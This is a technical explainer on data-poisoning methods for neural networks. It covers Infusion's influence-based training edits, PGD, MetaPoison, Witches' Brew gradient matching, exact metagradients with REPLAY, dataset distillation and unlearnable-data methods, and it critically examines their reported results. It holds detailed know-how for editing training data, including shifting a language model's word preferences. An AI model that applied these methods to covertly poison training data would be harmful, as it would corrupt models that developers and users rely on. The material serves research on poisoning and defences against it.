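$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta f),\qquad \Delta f=\varepsilon\sum_j\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial\delta_j}\right|$$

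Goodfellow and colleagues use the same solution to alter test images in a single step. If the budget instead limits the Euclidean length of the edit, the best δ points along the slope itself, and one step is still enough.

Rosser and colleagues nevertheless use projected gradient descent, with 50 steps. They cite Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who write the method for test pictures. Adapted to a training picture, it becomes

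$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g(z+\delta))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π returns any pixel that has crossed the limit to the nearest allowed value. The term g(z + δ) is the slope of f with respect to each pixel, computed at the picture as edited so far. Each step recomputes the slope because a network's response to its input is nonlinear, so the slope changes as the picture does. If every step used the slope at the original picture, 50 steps would all move in the same direction and have the same effect as one larger step.

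The line fitted to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) shows the difference. Here f is the prediction at x = 5, which starts at 3.93, and the editor moves the third input. With a fixed slope of −0.97, the editor would keep moving it left without end. If the editor instead recomputes the slope after each small move, keeping θ and v fixed, the slope weakens to −0.41 by the time the input reaches 2 and vanishes at about 1.27, where the editor stops. Refitting the line with the point there gives f = 5.70, compared with a best possible value of 5.85 when the input is near 0.85. So repeated steps avoid overshooting and get most of the available gain without refitting along the way.

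The search for edits could still get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues examined this problem for test images by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final loss was nearly the same every time, and it levelled off after a few steps. Training edits are a different problem because their gradients depend on an estimate of training's effect, but the result gives some reason to think that the starting point is not critical.

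The reported settings are not enough to determine how far Infusion's edits went. Rosser and colleagues give a step size of 0.001 and a limit of 1.0, but they do not specify whether each step uses the slope itself or only its sign. If it uses only the sign, 50 steps can move a pixel by at most 0.05, so the limit of 1.0 has no effect. This would be unusual, since *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), which describes an early version of the method, uses enough steps for the edit to reach the edge of the allowed range. If each step is proportional to the slope, the distance depends on how large the slopes are, which cannot be worked out from the settings.

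Two details suggest that the steps are sign-based. Mądry and colleagues use such steps, and Rosser and colleagues match their random-noise control to the edits by the largest change to any pixel, which is the natural measure for them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a move of 0.05 is about 13 steps on the 255-step scale. That is more than the 8 steps that Liu, Chen and Zhang allowed in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, and large enough to survive saving as an image file, unlike Koh and Liang's edits. The stated limit of 1.0 would let a pixel go from black to white on the same scale, so it does not keep the edits faint. They are faint because either the steps or the slopes were small.

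### Results on CIFAR-10

Rosser and colleagues took 200 test photographs, 20 from each class, and ran Infusion on each photograph once with each of the ten classes as the target. Each of the 2,000 runs edited its own set of 100 training pictures and then retrained the model.

| Measure | Result over 2,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Runs in which the target's probability rose | 2,000 |
| Average change in the target's probability | +0.232 (standard deviation 0.276) |
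| Average change in the target's log-odds | +5.14 (standard deviation 1.80) |
| Runs with the target as top answer, before | 200 (10%) |
| Runs with the target as top answer, after | 747 (37.35%) |

The rise in every run is the most impressive result, because it means the influence estimate got the direction right each time. The size of the rise varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. Since no run fell, a minority of large increases must account for much of the average.

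Log-odds, defined as log(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, help to explain the spread. The edits had a fairly consistent effect on this scale, and whether the answer flipped depended heavily on the target's initial probability. The typical shift of 5.14 multiplies the odds by about 170, which would raise a target from 1% to about 63%, but from 0.01% to only 1.7%. A shift of this size takes a class past 50% only if the classifier already gave it at least 0.6%.

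The success rate is lower than 37%, because the target was already the top answer in 10% of runs. Rosser and colleagues do not explain why, but it follows from the design. Each photograph has exactly one top class, and all ten classes were used as targets, so one run in ten started with the target on top. In most of those runs the target was presumably the photograph's true class. Of the remaining 1,800 runs, 547 succeeded, or about 30%. That figure is an inference, and it may include a few runs in which the classifier was wrong at first and the edits corrected it.

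Two of the supporting claims are weaker than they look. Rosser and colleagues write that the true class lost probability in all 2,000 experiments, which cannot be right for the 200 in which the true class was the target. They also report that the target's probability rose by 0.258 more than that of the other classes, and take this as confirmation that the effect is specific. But the ten probabilities always sum to 1, so if the target gains 0.232, the other nine must lose an average of 0.026 each, and the difference is 0.258 however that loss is divided. A better test would be whether the classifier still labels other photographs as before. Rosser and colleagues describe the rest of its behaviour as nearly unchanged, but their statistical summary covers only the photograph under attack.

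All the runs also appear to start from the same trained network. The experiment covers many photographs and targets, but it provides less evidence about how much the success rate would vary between networks.

Koh and Liang changed the classification of 77% of their photographs by editing 0.11% of the training set, and Infusion changed about 30% by editing 0.22%. Koh and Liang's dog-or-fish classifier had only one possible wrong answer, whereas Infusion had to produce a specified one out of nine, including unlikely ones, so its lower rate does not show that it is the worse method. The comparison does suggest that the earlier result depended a good deal on its easy setting.

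### Which direction, and which pictures

Infusion involves choosing which pictures to edit and how to change their pixels, and Rosser and colleagues tested each choice. In their work on rewriting, Luo and colleagues separate the same two factors by keeping the selected examples fixed and varying what they do to them.

To test whether the direction of the edits mattered, Rosser and colleagues replaced the calculated edits with random noise of the same maximum size. They ran 50 experiments with each method, including two methods that inserted relabelled copies of the photograph. Noise had almost no effect on the target's probability. The noise runs also involved retraining, so Infusion's gains did not come from repeating the last pass of training or from making 100 pictures slightly grainy.

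A linear estimate predicts this result. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise with an average of zero has, on average, no overlap with any given direction. There are 307,200 pixel values across 100 pictures. If their slopes were all the same size, calculated edits would add up 307,200 small gains. Random edits would mostly cancel, leaving a total about √307,200, or 554, times the size of the gain from one pixel, and would be as likely to lower f as to raise it. The calculated edits would therefore have over 500 times as much effect. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar when they added noise to training pictures to protect a classifier of handwritten digits. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of their altered test pictures, compared with 89% for a similar classifier trained without the noise.

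To test the choice of pictures, Rosser and colleagues ran Infusion with five selection rules:

- the 100 most negative scores, which is the standard method
- the 100 most positive scores
- the 100 largest scores regardless of sign
- 100 random pictures
- the last 100 pictures in training order

Editing the pictures with the most negative scores clearly had the strongest effect, while editing randomly selected pictures had a much weaker one. The target's probability also tended to rise more when the scores were more negative. So even a well-chosen edit direction doesn't reach its full effect unless the pictures are also selected carefully.

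It is less obvious why this rule works so well, since the score concerns a picture's weight, while the edit changes its content. In the line-fitting example, the three points have scores of 0.23, 0.92 and −1.15, so the rule correctly picks the third, which also has the steepest slope. But a point exactly on the fitted line would have a gradient of zero and therefore a score of zero, even though moving it sideways would still tilt the line.

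In an image classifier, the score and the slope are more likely to correspond. A picture that the model labels correctly with near certainty has a tiny gradient, which stays tiny when its pixels change slightly, so the picture has a score near zero and is a poor candidate for editing. This fits Koh and Liang's observation that ambiguous pictures are the most useful to attack. It does not explain why pictures with negative scores work better than those with positive scores, since the linear formula for an edit depends only on the slopes.

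One possible explanation is that a picture with a strongly negative score offers an easy gain. If an edit makes a training car so easy to recognise that its gradient falls to zero, the car stops pushing the classifier away from "ship", and the predicted gain is the same as from deleting it. Some of Infusion's effect might come from neutralising pictures in this way. Comparing Infusion with deleting the 100 pictures would help to settle the question, but Rosser and colleagues did not include that baseline.

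They also did not test the most direct selection rule, which is to choose the 100 training pictures whose edits could gain the most. By the linear formula, an edit to one picture can gain at most ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of its pixels. Computing that sum takes one more differentiation per picture. Koh and Liang had already proposed using the size of these slopes to measure how vulnerable a model is to edited training data.

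The controls also do not show how much the curvature correction contributes. Random noise is a very weak baseline, and almost any direction related to f should beat it. Leaving out EK-FAC and setting v = ∇θf would still change pixels so that training pushed the parameters roughly towards the target. This would take much less computation, but the CIFAR-10 experiments do not show how much worse it would do.

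## What other methods compute gradients from data to behaviour?

Infusion computes its edits from one trained network, using a formula for how the minimum of the loss would shift if the data changed. Other methods work with the training steps instead. Each step is ordinary arithmetic, so the chain rule applies, and in principle one can differentiate a whole run, from the pixels of a training picture to the behaviour of the finished model. The resulting derivative is called a metagradient. Researchers have computed it exactly, cut it short after a couple of steps, or replaced it with an objective that takes less compute and pushes the data in a similar direction.

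### The metagradient of a single step

Suppose a run consists of one step of plain gradient descent, with step size η, on n examples with weights wᵢ:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_0)$$

By the chain rule, the derivative of f with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial f(\theta_1)}{\partial w_i}=-\frac{\eta}{n}\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1),\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta_0)\big\rangle$$

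Apart from the constant, this is the dot product of the gradients for the behaviour and the example. It is positive when training on zᵢ moves the parameters in a direction that raises f. To edit the example instead of reweighting it, one differentiates the same dot product with respect to the pixels, holding ∇θf(θ₁) fixed.

Infusion's formula has the same form, except that v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇θf takes the place of η∇θf. An influence function therefore adds the inverse curvature, which accounts for all the later steps. To see why, suppose training continues near a minimum on slightly edited data. In a direction with curvature h, the edit pushes the parameters again at every step, while the rest of the loss pulls them back and shrinks the accumulated shift by a factor of 1 − ηh. After T steps, the response to a push of size 1 is

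$$\eta\big[1+(1-\eta h)+\dots+(1-\eta h)^{T-1}\big]=\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^T}{h}$$

With a small enough step size, this approaches 1/h, the value given by the inverse Hessian. In the line-fitting example, h is 14/3. With a step size of 0.1, the slope of f for the third input builds up as follows.

| Steps differentiated | Slope of f for the third input |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −0.69 |
| 5 | −0.93 |
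| All (influence function) | −0.97 |

Two steps capture 72% of the full effect here because the curvature is steep. In a nearly flat direction with h = 0.01, the response would eventually reach 100, but after two steps it would be only 0.2. Differentiating through a few steps therefore misses most of the effect in such directions. An influence function instead overstates the effect when training stops long before the response is complete, and damping partly corrects for this. The dot product is specific to plain gradient descent. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each parameter's step, which changes the formula.

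### Running training in reverse

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) computed a gradient from data to behaviour for a much simpler kind of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that depends only on some of the training points, mostly those close to it. Training finds the exact optimum, so they could derive the gradient from the optimum's properties without following the training steps. They then moved an added training point in the direction that increased the classifier's error.

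*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes the procedure in more detail. The added point starts as a copy of a real one with its label flipped. The gradient is valid only while the same points determine the boundary, so the method takes small steps and recomputes the solution after each one.

For models trained by minimising a smooth loss, the same reasoning leads to the inverse Hessian of the influence formula. With p parameters, the direct calculation takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p², as Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. Faster solvers avoid storing the matrix, but they still require that training has reached its optimum precisely.

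Their alternative was to treat training as a fixed number of steps, T, and differentiate through those. Normally this means storing the parameters after every step, because the backward calculation needs them. Back-gradient optimisation avoids the storage by undoing the training:

1. Train for T steps and compute the slope of f with respect to the final parameters.
2. Work out how the data affected the latest step, and add this contribution to the metagradient.
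3. Pass the slope of f back through that step.
4. Undo the step by adding back the gradient that training had subtracted, then repeat from step 2 until the start of the run.

The time grows in proportion to T, but the memory does not. Muñoz-González and colleagues state that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced backwards exactly. However, their algorithm undoes each step with the gradient at the later parameters, while training used the gradient at the earlier ones. In the line-fitting example with a step size of 0.1, one step forward and one step back would return the slope to only 78% of its original distance from the minimum. Smaller steps reduce the error. Engstrom and colleagues note that plain gradient descent is not reversible, and that even reversible methods have problems with numerical precision.

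Muñoz-González and colleagues added copies of real examples with changed labels and optimised the contents of the copies, rather than editing existing examples in place. On a spam-filtering task with 100 training emails, controlling 15% of the training data raised the error of two linear classifiers to up to 30%, and that of a small neural network to 25%. They also attacked a linear classifier of handwritten digits trained on 1,000 images. Adding less than 4% more images raised its error on the digit 8 from about 20% to 50%, and it labelled most of the misread 8s as 3s, as the attack intended.

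Adding ten optimised images to 1,000 pictures of three digits only slightly raised the error of their convolutional network, the type usually used for images. The same attack on a linear classifier raised its error from 2% to 4.3%, while adding randomly relabelled images raised it only to 2.1%. They suggested that deep networks might be more resistant to poisoning than other models, but called for a fuller study because this was one small experiment.

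### Two steps through many networks

Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *MetaPoison*, got much better results by differentiating through fewer steps. Muñoz-González and colleagues had used between 60 and 200 steps, and MetaPoison uses two:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(D+\delta,\theta_0),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\nabla_\theta L(D+\delta,\theta_1)$$

$$\delta\leftarrow\Pi\big(\delta+\beta\,\nabla_\delta f(\theta_2)\big)$$

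Here D + δ is the edited training set, α and β are the step sizes of training and editing, and Π enforces the limits on the edits, as in PGD. MetaPoison averages this gradient over 24 networks, each at a different stage of training. After every update to the edits, each network trains for one more pass through the unedited data. A network that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random parameters.

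The attack uses many networks because the attacker does not know which random starting point or order of examples the real training run will use. Huang and colleagues found that edits computed from a single network worked on that network at that point in its training but failed on new ones. A long calculation through a single run makes this overfitting worse, because it fits the edits to details of a run that will never be repeated.

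They also cite a proof that, under mild conditions, the error from stopping after a few steps falls exponentially as the number of steps grows. The error in the geometric series above also falls exponentially, but the rate depends on the curvature, so it falls very slowly in flat directions. Averaging over networks does not recover those slow effects. The experiments suggest that, for this goal, capturing them matters less than working on an unfamiliar network.

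Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on CIFAR-10, using all 50,000 training pictures and networks trained from scratch. They allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255, along with a slight shift in colour, and left the labels correct. In one test they edited pictures of dogs so that networks trained on them would classify a particular photograph of a bird as a dog. They repeated this for ten bird photographs and trained six networks on each edited dataset. With 500 edited pictures, or 1% of the data, the attack succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the type of network and the pair of classes. The success rate fell sharply as the edited share dropped from 1% to 0.1%, though even a single edited picture occasionally worked.

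When an already trained network was fine-tuned, about 25 edited pictures (0.05%) were enough to succeed every time. Computing 500 edited pictures took about six hours on one GPU.

### Matching the direction of a gradient

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, replaced the metagradient with an easier objective. If the attacker could insert the bird photograph with the label "dog", training would lower the loss on that example and so raise f directly. The attacker can't insert it, but can edit other pictures until their combined gradient points the same way. Let g be the gradient that the mislabelled photograph would contribute. *Witches' Brew* minimises

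$$\mathcal{B}(\delta)=1-\frac{\big\langle g,\;\sum_i\nabla_\theta L(z_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big\rangle}{\|g\|\;\big\|\sum_i\nabla_\theta L(z_i+\delta_i,\theta)\big\|}$$

where the sum covers only the edited pictures. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so 𝓑 is 0 when they point in exactly the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. The cosine ignores their lengths, which vary too much during training for an exact match to be feasible.

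Gradient matching avoids the Hessian because its objective concerns only the direction of the next training step, not where the parameters would eventually settle. It keeps the parameters θ fixed and differentiates the edited pictures' gradients once with respect to their pixels. The calculation involves no other pictures, so the computation needed depends on how many pictures are edited, not on the size of the dataset.

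Geiping and colleagues also proved that if the full training gradient keeps pointing at least partly in the direction of g, and the training steps are small enough, every ordinary step lowers the loss on the mislabelled photograph. This alignment has to last for almost the whole run, from an unknown starting point, but the method creates it at only one set of parameters. When they measured the alignment, it stayed positive on average throughout training on edited data. On unedited data it turned negative after the first phase, as expected if the network was learning the correct answer.

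The attack succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. Both attacks edited 1% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 16 steps, and were tested on ten target photographs, with eight newly trained networks for each.

The result depended on accounting for data augmentation, the common practice of randomly shifting and flipping pictures during training. Edits computed without augmentation succeeded every time against networks trained without it, but only 32.5% of the time against networks trained with it. Applying random shifts and flips while computing the edits raised that rate to about 91%. On a stricter benchmark, with changes of up to 8 steps, the edits succeeded 45% of the time against ResNet-18 and only 8% of the time against VGG11, a network with a different design.

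Geiping and colleagues then moved to ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs. They edited 0.05% of the pictures, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps, and 80% of the attacks on newly trained ResNet-18 networks succeeded. The calculation took less than four hours on one graphics processor, whereas they estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days. These results contradict Muñoz-González and colleagues' suspicion that deep networks resist poisoning.

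Infusion succeeded about 30% of the time after repeating only the last pass of training. Geiping and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and their method makes no curvature correction. The comparison is imperfect because their CIFAR-10 budget was over four times as large, their edited pictures all came from the target class, and their optimisation took 250 steps from each of eight random starts. Their results still show that invisible edits can work after full retraining, and that the edits can be effective without the inverse Hessian.

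### Exact metagradients at scale

Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating the whole run. Let sₜ be the state of training after step t, meaning the parameters and any running averages that the optimiser keeps, and let hₜ be the rule that turns sₜ into sₜ₊₁. The metagradient is a sum over all the steps:

$$\nabla_\delta f=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\partial f}{\partial s_t}\cdot\frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1},\delta)}{\partial\delta}$$

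Each term multiplies the effect of the data on one step by the effect of that step on the final behaviour. The calculation runs backwards from the last step and needs the state at every step. Ordinary software would store every intermediate number in the run, which takes terabytes even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Storing only the states between steps uses less memory, but still requires a copy of the model for each of the T steps.

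The REPLAY algorithm saves a few training states and recomputes the rest. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment, divides it into k smaller ones in the same way, and keeps subdividing the last one until it holds k consecutive states. After differentiating through these states, it deletes them and moves on to the ones just before. REPLAY stores about k logₖT states for a run of T steps and repeats the equivalent of logₖT training runs. For 4,096 steps, k = 2 means storing about 24 states and repeating the training 12 times, while k = 16 means storing about 48 states and repeating it 3 times. All randomness must stay fixed so that the reruns reproduce the original states.

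REPLAY reruns training steps instead of reversing them, so it avoids the error in back-gradient optimisation. It still needs a lot of compute, because in addition to the reruns, differentiating through a training step takes two to three times as many operations as the backward pass in that step.

Engstrom and colleagues also shortened the calculation at larger scales. To choose fine-tuning examples for a language model with 2 billion parameters, they gave the examples extra weight at only one step, 150 steps before the end of training, and used the result to estimate the effect of including each example throughout. Training on the selected examples instead of all the data raised accuracy from 35.2% to 36.7% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 41.2% to 42.5% on a test of general knowledge.

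### Why the training has to be smooth

Exact metagradients were nearly useless for ordinary training runs. Many were infinite, and following them generally did not improve f. The calculation was correct, but f changed so erratically with the data that its slope at one point poorly predicted its value even a short distance away. This fits Schioppa and colleagues' finding that two runs with slightly different data can diverge exponentially.

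Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for training methods that respond more smoothly, a property they call metasmoothness. To measure it, they trained a network three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. They then checked whether each parameter moved the same way in both halves of the shift, giving more weight to parameters that moved further. The score runs from −1 to 1, and it strongly predicted how much an editor could change f by following metagradients.

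Wider networks scored better on smoothness, as did networks that normalised their internal values before each nonlinear function instead of after it, and networks with a scaled-down final output. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the most accurate ones, so an editor who also controls the training loses little accuracy by making these changes. An attacker without that control has to hope that edits computed on a smooth network will work on an ordinary one.

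Their poisoning experiment tested both cases. They divided CIFAR-10 into 40,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test pictures, and set out to lower accuracy on all kinds of pictures, not just one photograph. The measurement f was the average loss on the validation pictures. The editor could change the first 1,000 training pictures, or 2.5%, which started out as the real pictures with their real labels. Each round of editing had three parts:

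- Train a new network from random parameters on a newly shuffled training set containing the current edits. The network makes 12 passes through the data, according to the description, though the list of settings gives 18.
- Use REPLAY to compute the metagradient of the loss on a random batch of validation pictures.
- Move every edited value a fixed distance in the direction that raises this loss, then bring any invalid pixel or label back into the valid range.

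The edits lowered test accuracy from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on the unedited data. Under the same limits, the strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. That attack first picks bad parameters and then looks for data that would keep training at those parameters. Most of the edits' effect carried over when Engstrom and colleagues inserted the same edited pictures into the training set of an ordinary, less smooth network, whose accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

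A loss of 14 points from editing 2.5% of the data is a large effect. Every round began with a new network, so the edits could not depend on one lucky starting point. But we can learn little about small edits from this experiment, because a pixel could take any valid value and the labels could change too, even to mixtures of several classes. Engstrom and colleagues did not try to hide the changes or choose the most useful pictures.

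### Learning a whole training set

The same gradients can create a training set from scratch. In *Dataset Distillation*, Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2018) compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into ten artificial images, one per digit. They started with random pixels, trained a network on them for a few steps, measured its loss on the real images, and differentiated back through those steps to improve the pixels. Three training steps on the finished images raised a network's accuracy from 13% to 94%, compared with 99% for full training.

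This worked only for a network with the same initial parameters as the one used to compute the images. For networks with new random parameters, Wang and colleagues needed 100 images to reach about 80%. They also proved that, for a simple linear model with D inputs, no set of fewer than D artificial examples can bring the model to the optimum in one step from every starting point.

Learning a tiny dataset is in some ways much easier than editing a large one. The artificial images are the only training data, so they determine every step, while Infusion edits just 100 pictures and the other 44,900 also affect training. The artificial images also have no original to resemble, so no ε applies. And because the run lasts only a few steps, computing the exact metagradient takes little compute. But the model has to learn the whole task from a handful of images, whereas an editor can rely on the rest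 of the dataset for everything except the behaviour they want to change.

Later work on distillation developed in a similar way to the work on poisoning. According to *Minimizing the Accumulated Trajectory Error to Improve Dataset Distillation* (2022), the original method performed poorly, and researchers turned to matching the gradients of the artificial data and the real data. *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues, 2022) extended the match to many steps, so that a network trained on the artificial images reaches a similar state to one trained on real data.

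*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal et al., 2019) trains a generator to make the examples instead of optimising each pixel separately. The generator turns random numbers and a label into an artificial image. A new network trains on a series of these images, and the metagradient of the network's loss on real data is used to update the generator. Each round uses a different random network, often with a different architecture, so the generator's images can't be fitted to just one network. Training on the resulting data was nine times faster than training on real data.

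Such and colleagues also ran into unstable metagradients, and their training diverged whenever they increased the number of steps. They fixed this by learning the length and direction of each weight vector separately. Like Engstrom and colleagues, they had to change how the networks trained before the metagradients became useful.

The methods for editing or adding examples to a larger dataset compare as follows.

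| Method | What it differentiates | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | The position of the loss's minimum | One trained model and an approximation of the curvature | Real training may stop early or drift away |
| Back-gradient optimisation | Every step, undoing each in turn | Time proportional to the number of steps, with little storage | Undoing a step is inexact |
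| MetaPoison | Two steps, from 24 networks | Repeated training of all 24 networks | Misses effects that build up slowly |
| Gradient matching | The direction of one step | One trained model, and gradients for the edited examples only | The match may not last through training |
| REPLAY | Every step, exactly | Several training runs for each metagradient | The slope is a poor guide unless training is smooth |

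## What can the edits be optimised for?

Infusion can use any differentiable objective f without changes to the mathematics, because f enters the calculation only through the vector v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇θf. Rosser and colleagues write that changing the objective means recomputing a single gradient. This slightly understates the work, because the editor also has to multiply the new gradient by the inverse curvature matrix, score the training set again and compute new edits.

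Researchers have tried four broad kinds of objective.

| What f measures | Typical form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction | Log-probability of a chosen answer | Label a photograph of a car "ship" |
| A preference between outputs | Log-probability of one word minus that of another | Write "cat" where "bee" is correct |
| General performance | Average loss on examples outside the training set | Spoil a classifier trained on scraped pictures |
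| Internal structure | A property of the network's parameters | Strengthen one circuit inside a language model |

### One prediction

Infusion's general objective is the average log-probability of the wanted outputs over a measurement set M:

$$f(\theta)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\log p_\theta(m)$$

In the image experiments, M contains one photograph with its target class. For text, each m is a passage, and its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

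With only one photograph, it makes no difference whether f is the probability p or its logarithm. The gradient of log p is the gradient of p divided by p, so both point the same way, rank the training pictures identically and give the same sign-based steps. The choice matters when M has several members. Suppose the target has probability 0.001 for one member and 0.5 for another, and an edit slightly raises the network's raw score for the target on both. Per unit of score, log p rises by 0.999 on the first and 0.5 on the second, while p rises by 0.001 and 0.25. Using p therefore almost ignores the cases where the target is unlikely, while using log p gives them most of the weight.

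### A preference between two outputs

For their language model, Rosser and colleagues wanted one animal word in place of another. They collected passages in which a particular word, such as "bee", was the correct next word, and compared its probability with that of a target word, such as "cat":

$$f(\theta)=\sum_{\text{positions where "bee" is correct}}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{cat})-\log p_\theta(\text{bee})\big]$$

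Each term is negative when the model gives "bee" a higher probability than "cat", and positive when "cat" is more probable. It depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it does not change if both rise or fall in the same proportion.

Two invented positions show how this f behaves.

| Position | Before: bee, cat | After: bee, cat | Term before | Term after | Gain in f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
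| 1 | 0.90, 0.0001 | 0.90, 0.001 | −9.10 | −6.80 | 2.30 |
| 2 | 0.30, 0.25 | 0.28, 0.31 | −0.18 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

At position 1, "cat" becomes ten times as likely but still has almost no chance of appearing, while at position 2 the model's preference changes. Position 1 contributes 89% of the gain in f, although a reader might see a change only at position 2.

The same f can also rise without "cat" becoming more likely. If the probability of "bee" falls from 0.60 to 0.30 while that of "cat" stays at 0.02, f rises by 0.69, even though the lost probability may have gone to "fly".

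### When f rises and behaviour does not

A differentiable f responds to changes too small to flip the model's answer, so it can improve with no visible result.

Rosser and colleagues encountered this with a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, trained to encrypt text by shifting each letter a stated number of places through a 29-letter alphabet. In one experiment, the prompt specified a shift of 16 and the edits targeted a shift of 9. The log-probability of the target shift rose by 2.24 relative to the correct one, more than for any other shift. This multiplied the odds of the target shift over the correct one by about nine, but the model still gave the correct answer a high probability. In their animal experiments, too, f usually rose while the preferred word rarely changed.

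An editor could choose an f that follows the visible answer more closely. One candidate is the share of "cat" in the combined probability of the two words:

$$s=\frac{p(\text{cat})}{p(\text{cat})+p(\text{bee})}$$

Its slope with respect to the log-ratio is s(1 − s), which is about 0.25 at position 2 and 0.0001 at position 1. This objective would give position 2 over 2,000 times as much weight, directing the edits to positions where the model is already undecided. But when the model is confident everywhere, as in the cipher task, the slope is almost zero and gives the edits little direction. Infusion's experiments used only the log-probability and the contrastive sum, so they do not show whether a different f would have changed more answers for the same budget.

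### General performance

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Hapuarachchi and Xiong, 2026) divides data poisoning into two kinds by objective. Integrity attacks change a model's answers to particular inputs, as Infusion does. Generalisation attacks lower the model's accuracy on all inputs, so their f is the average loss on examples outside the training set. Engstrom and colleagues followed the exact metagradient of that loss.

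Data owners who want to make their pictures useless for training generally optimise something cheaper. Hapuarachchi and Xiong describe several substitutes:

- The error-maximising method trains a network on the original pictures, freezes it, and edits each training picture to raise its loss.
- The error-minimising method alternates between training a network and editing the pictures to lower their loss, so that there appears to be nothing left to learn from them.
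- The neural tangent method replaces the network with a formula for how a very wide network would respond to training, then edits the pictures to raise the loss on separate validation pictures.

Error-minimising and error-maximising edits have opposite objectives, but both can lower a model's accuracy. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on unedited CIFAR-10 pictures reached 91.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 24.8% with error-minimising edits, and to 19.1% with a variant of the error-maximising method that pushes each picture towards a chosen wrong label.

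Liu and colleagues suggest that such edits all provide a shortcut, a faint pattern that identifies the label and is easier to learn than the picture's content. Their own method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), creates the shortcut directly. They first train a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the pixels, on the original pictures. For each picture x with label y, they then use PGD to find a pattern δ that minimises

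$$0.9\;\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{lin}(\delta),\,y\big)+0.1\;\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{lin}(x-\delta),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

and publish x − δ. CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the linear classifier can read the label from the pattern alone. KL measures how far its prediction for the edited picture is from an even spread over all the classes. A network trained on the published pictures can identify each label from the subtracted pattern, so it has little reason to learn what a bird looks like.

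ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 92.1% to 12.8%, where random guessing scores 10%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it fell from 66.0% to 2.3%. To check that the network had learned the patterns, Liu and colleagues put patterns from random training pictures on unrelated test pictures. The network predicted the pattern's label 96% of the time. The first term of the objective causes nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Without it, accuracy stayed at 90.7%, while removing the second term instead left accuracy at 13.1%. Computing the edits for all of CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 15 hours for the slowest method they tested.

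PIL does not use the gradient of the finished network's accuracy to choose its edits, and this shows when some of the data is left unedited. A network trained only on the unedited 40% of CIFAR-10 reached 88.56% accuracy, and adding the other 60% in edited form raised this to 89.71%. The edited images therefore contributed almost nothing to accuracy but did not reduce it.

Liu and colleagues explain this with the gradient of one training step. Let α be the edited share of the data, L_u the loss on edited pictures and L_c the loss on clean ones. A step of size η changes the clean loss by about

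$$-\eta\,\nabla L_c\cdot\big[\alpha\nabla L_u+(1-\alpha)\nabla L_c\big]$$

If the two gradients are perpendicular, the first product is zero and the change is −η(1 − α)‖∇L_c‖². Learning from the clean pictures then continues, but more slowly. The measured gradients were nearly perpendicular only after the early part of training. Their cosine similarity was 0.63 before training and 0.28 after two passes, then stayed within about 0.12 of zero. These measurements also came from networks training on edited data rather than on a mixture.

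The difference between worthless and harmful data explains an apparent conflict with Engstrom and colleagues, who lowered accuracy by 14 points by editing 2.5% of the pictures. Their objective rewarded damage to what the network learned from the other pictures, and their edits did not have to be small. PIL suits an owner who wants to withhold the value of their own pictures, but it would not help someone trying to spoil a model that has plenty of other data.

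### Internal structure

The objectives described so far measure a network's outputs. But two networks can give the same outputs on every available test, yet compute them differently and disagree on new kinds of input. Wang and Murfet therefore choose training data to influence the network's internal computation, a method they call patterning.

An observable φ is a number computed from a network's parameters, and μ is its average over many networks with parameters close to the trained ones, with more weight given to networks with lower loss. For one component of a network, φ can be the rise in loss when only that component's parameters vary. In that case, μ shows how tightly the training data constrain the component.

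A susceptibility measures how μ responds when a training example z gets slightly more weight. Up to a constant factor, it equals

$$\chi_z=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\varphi,\;\ell_z-L\big]$$

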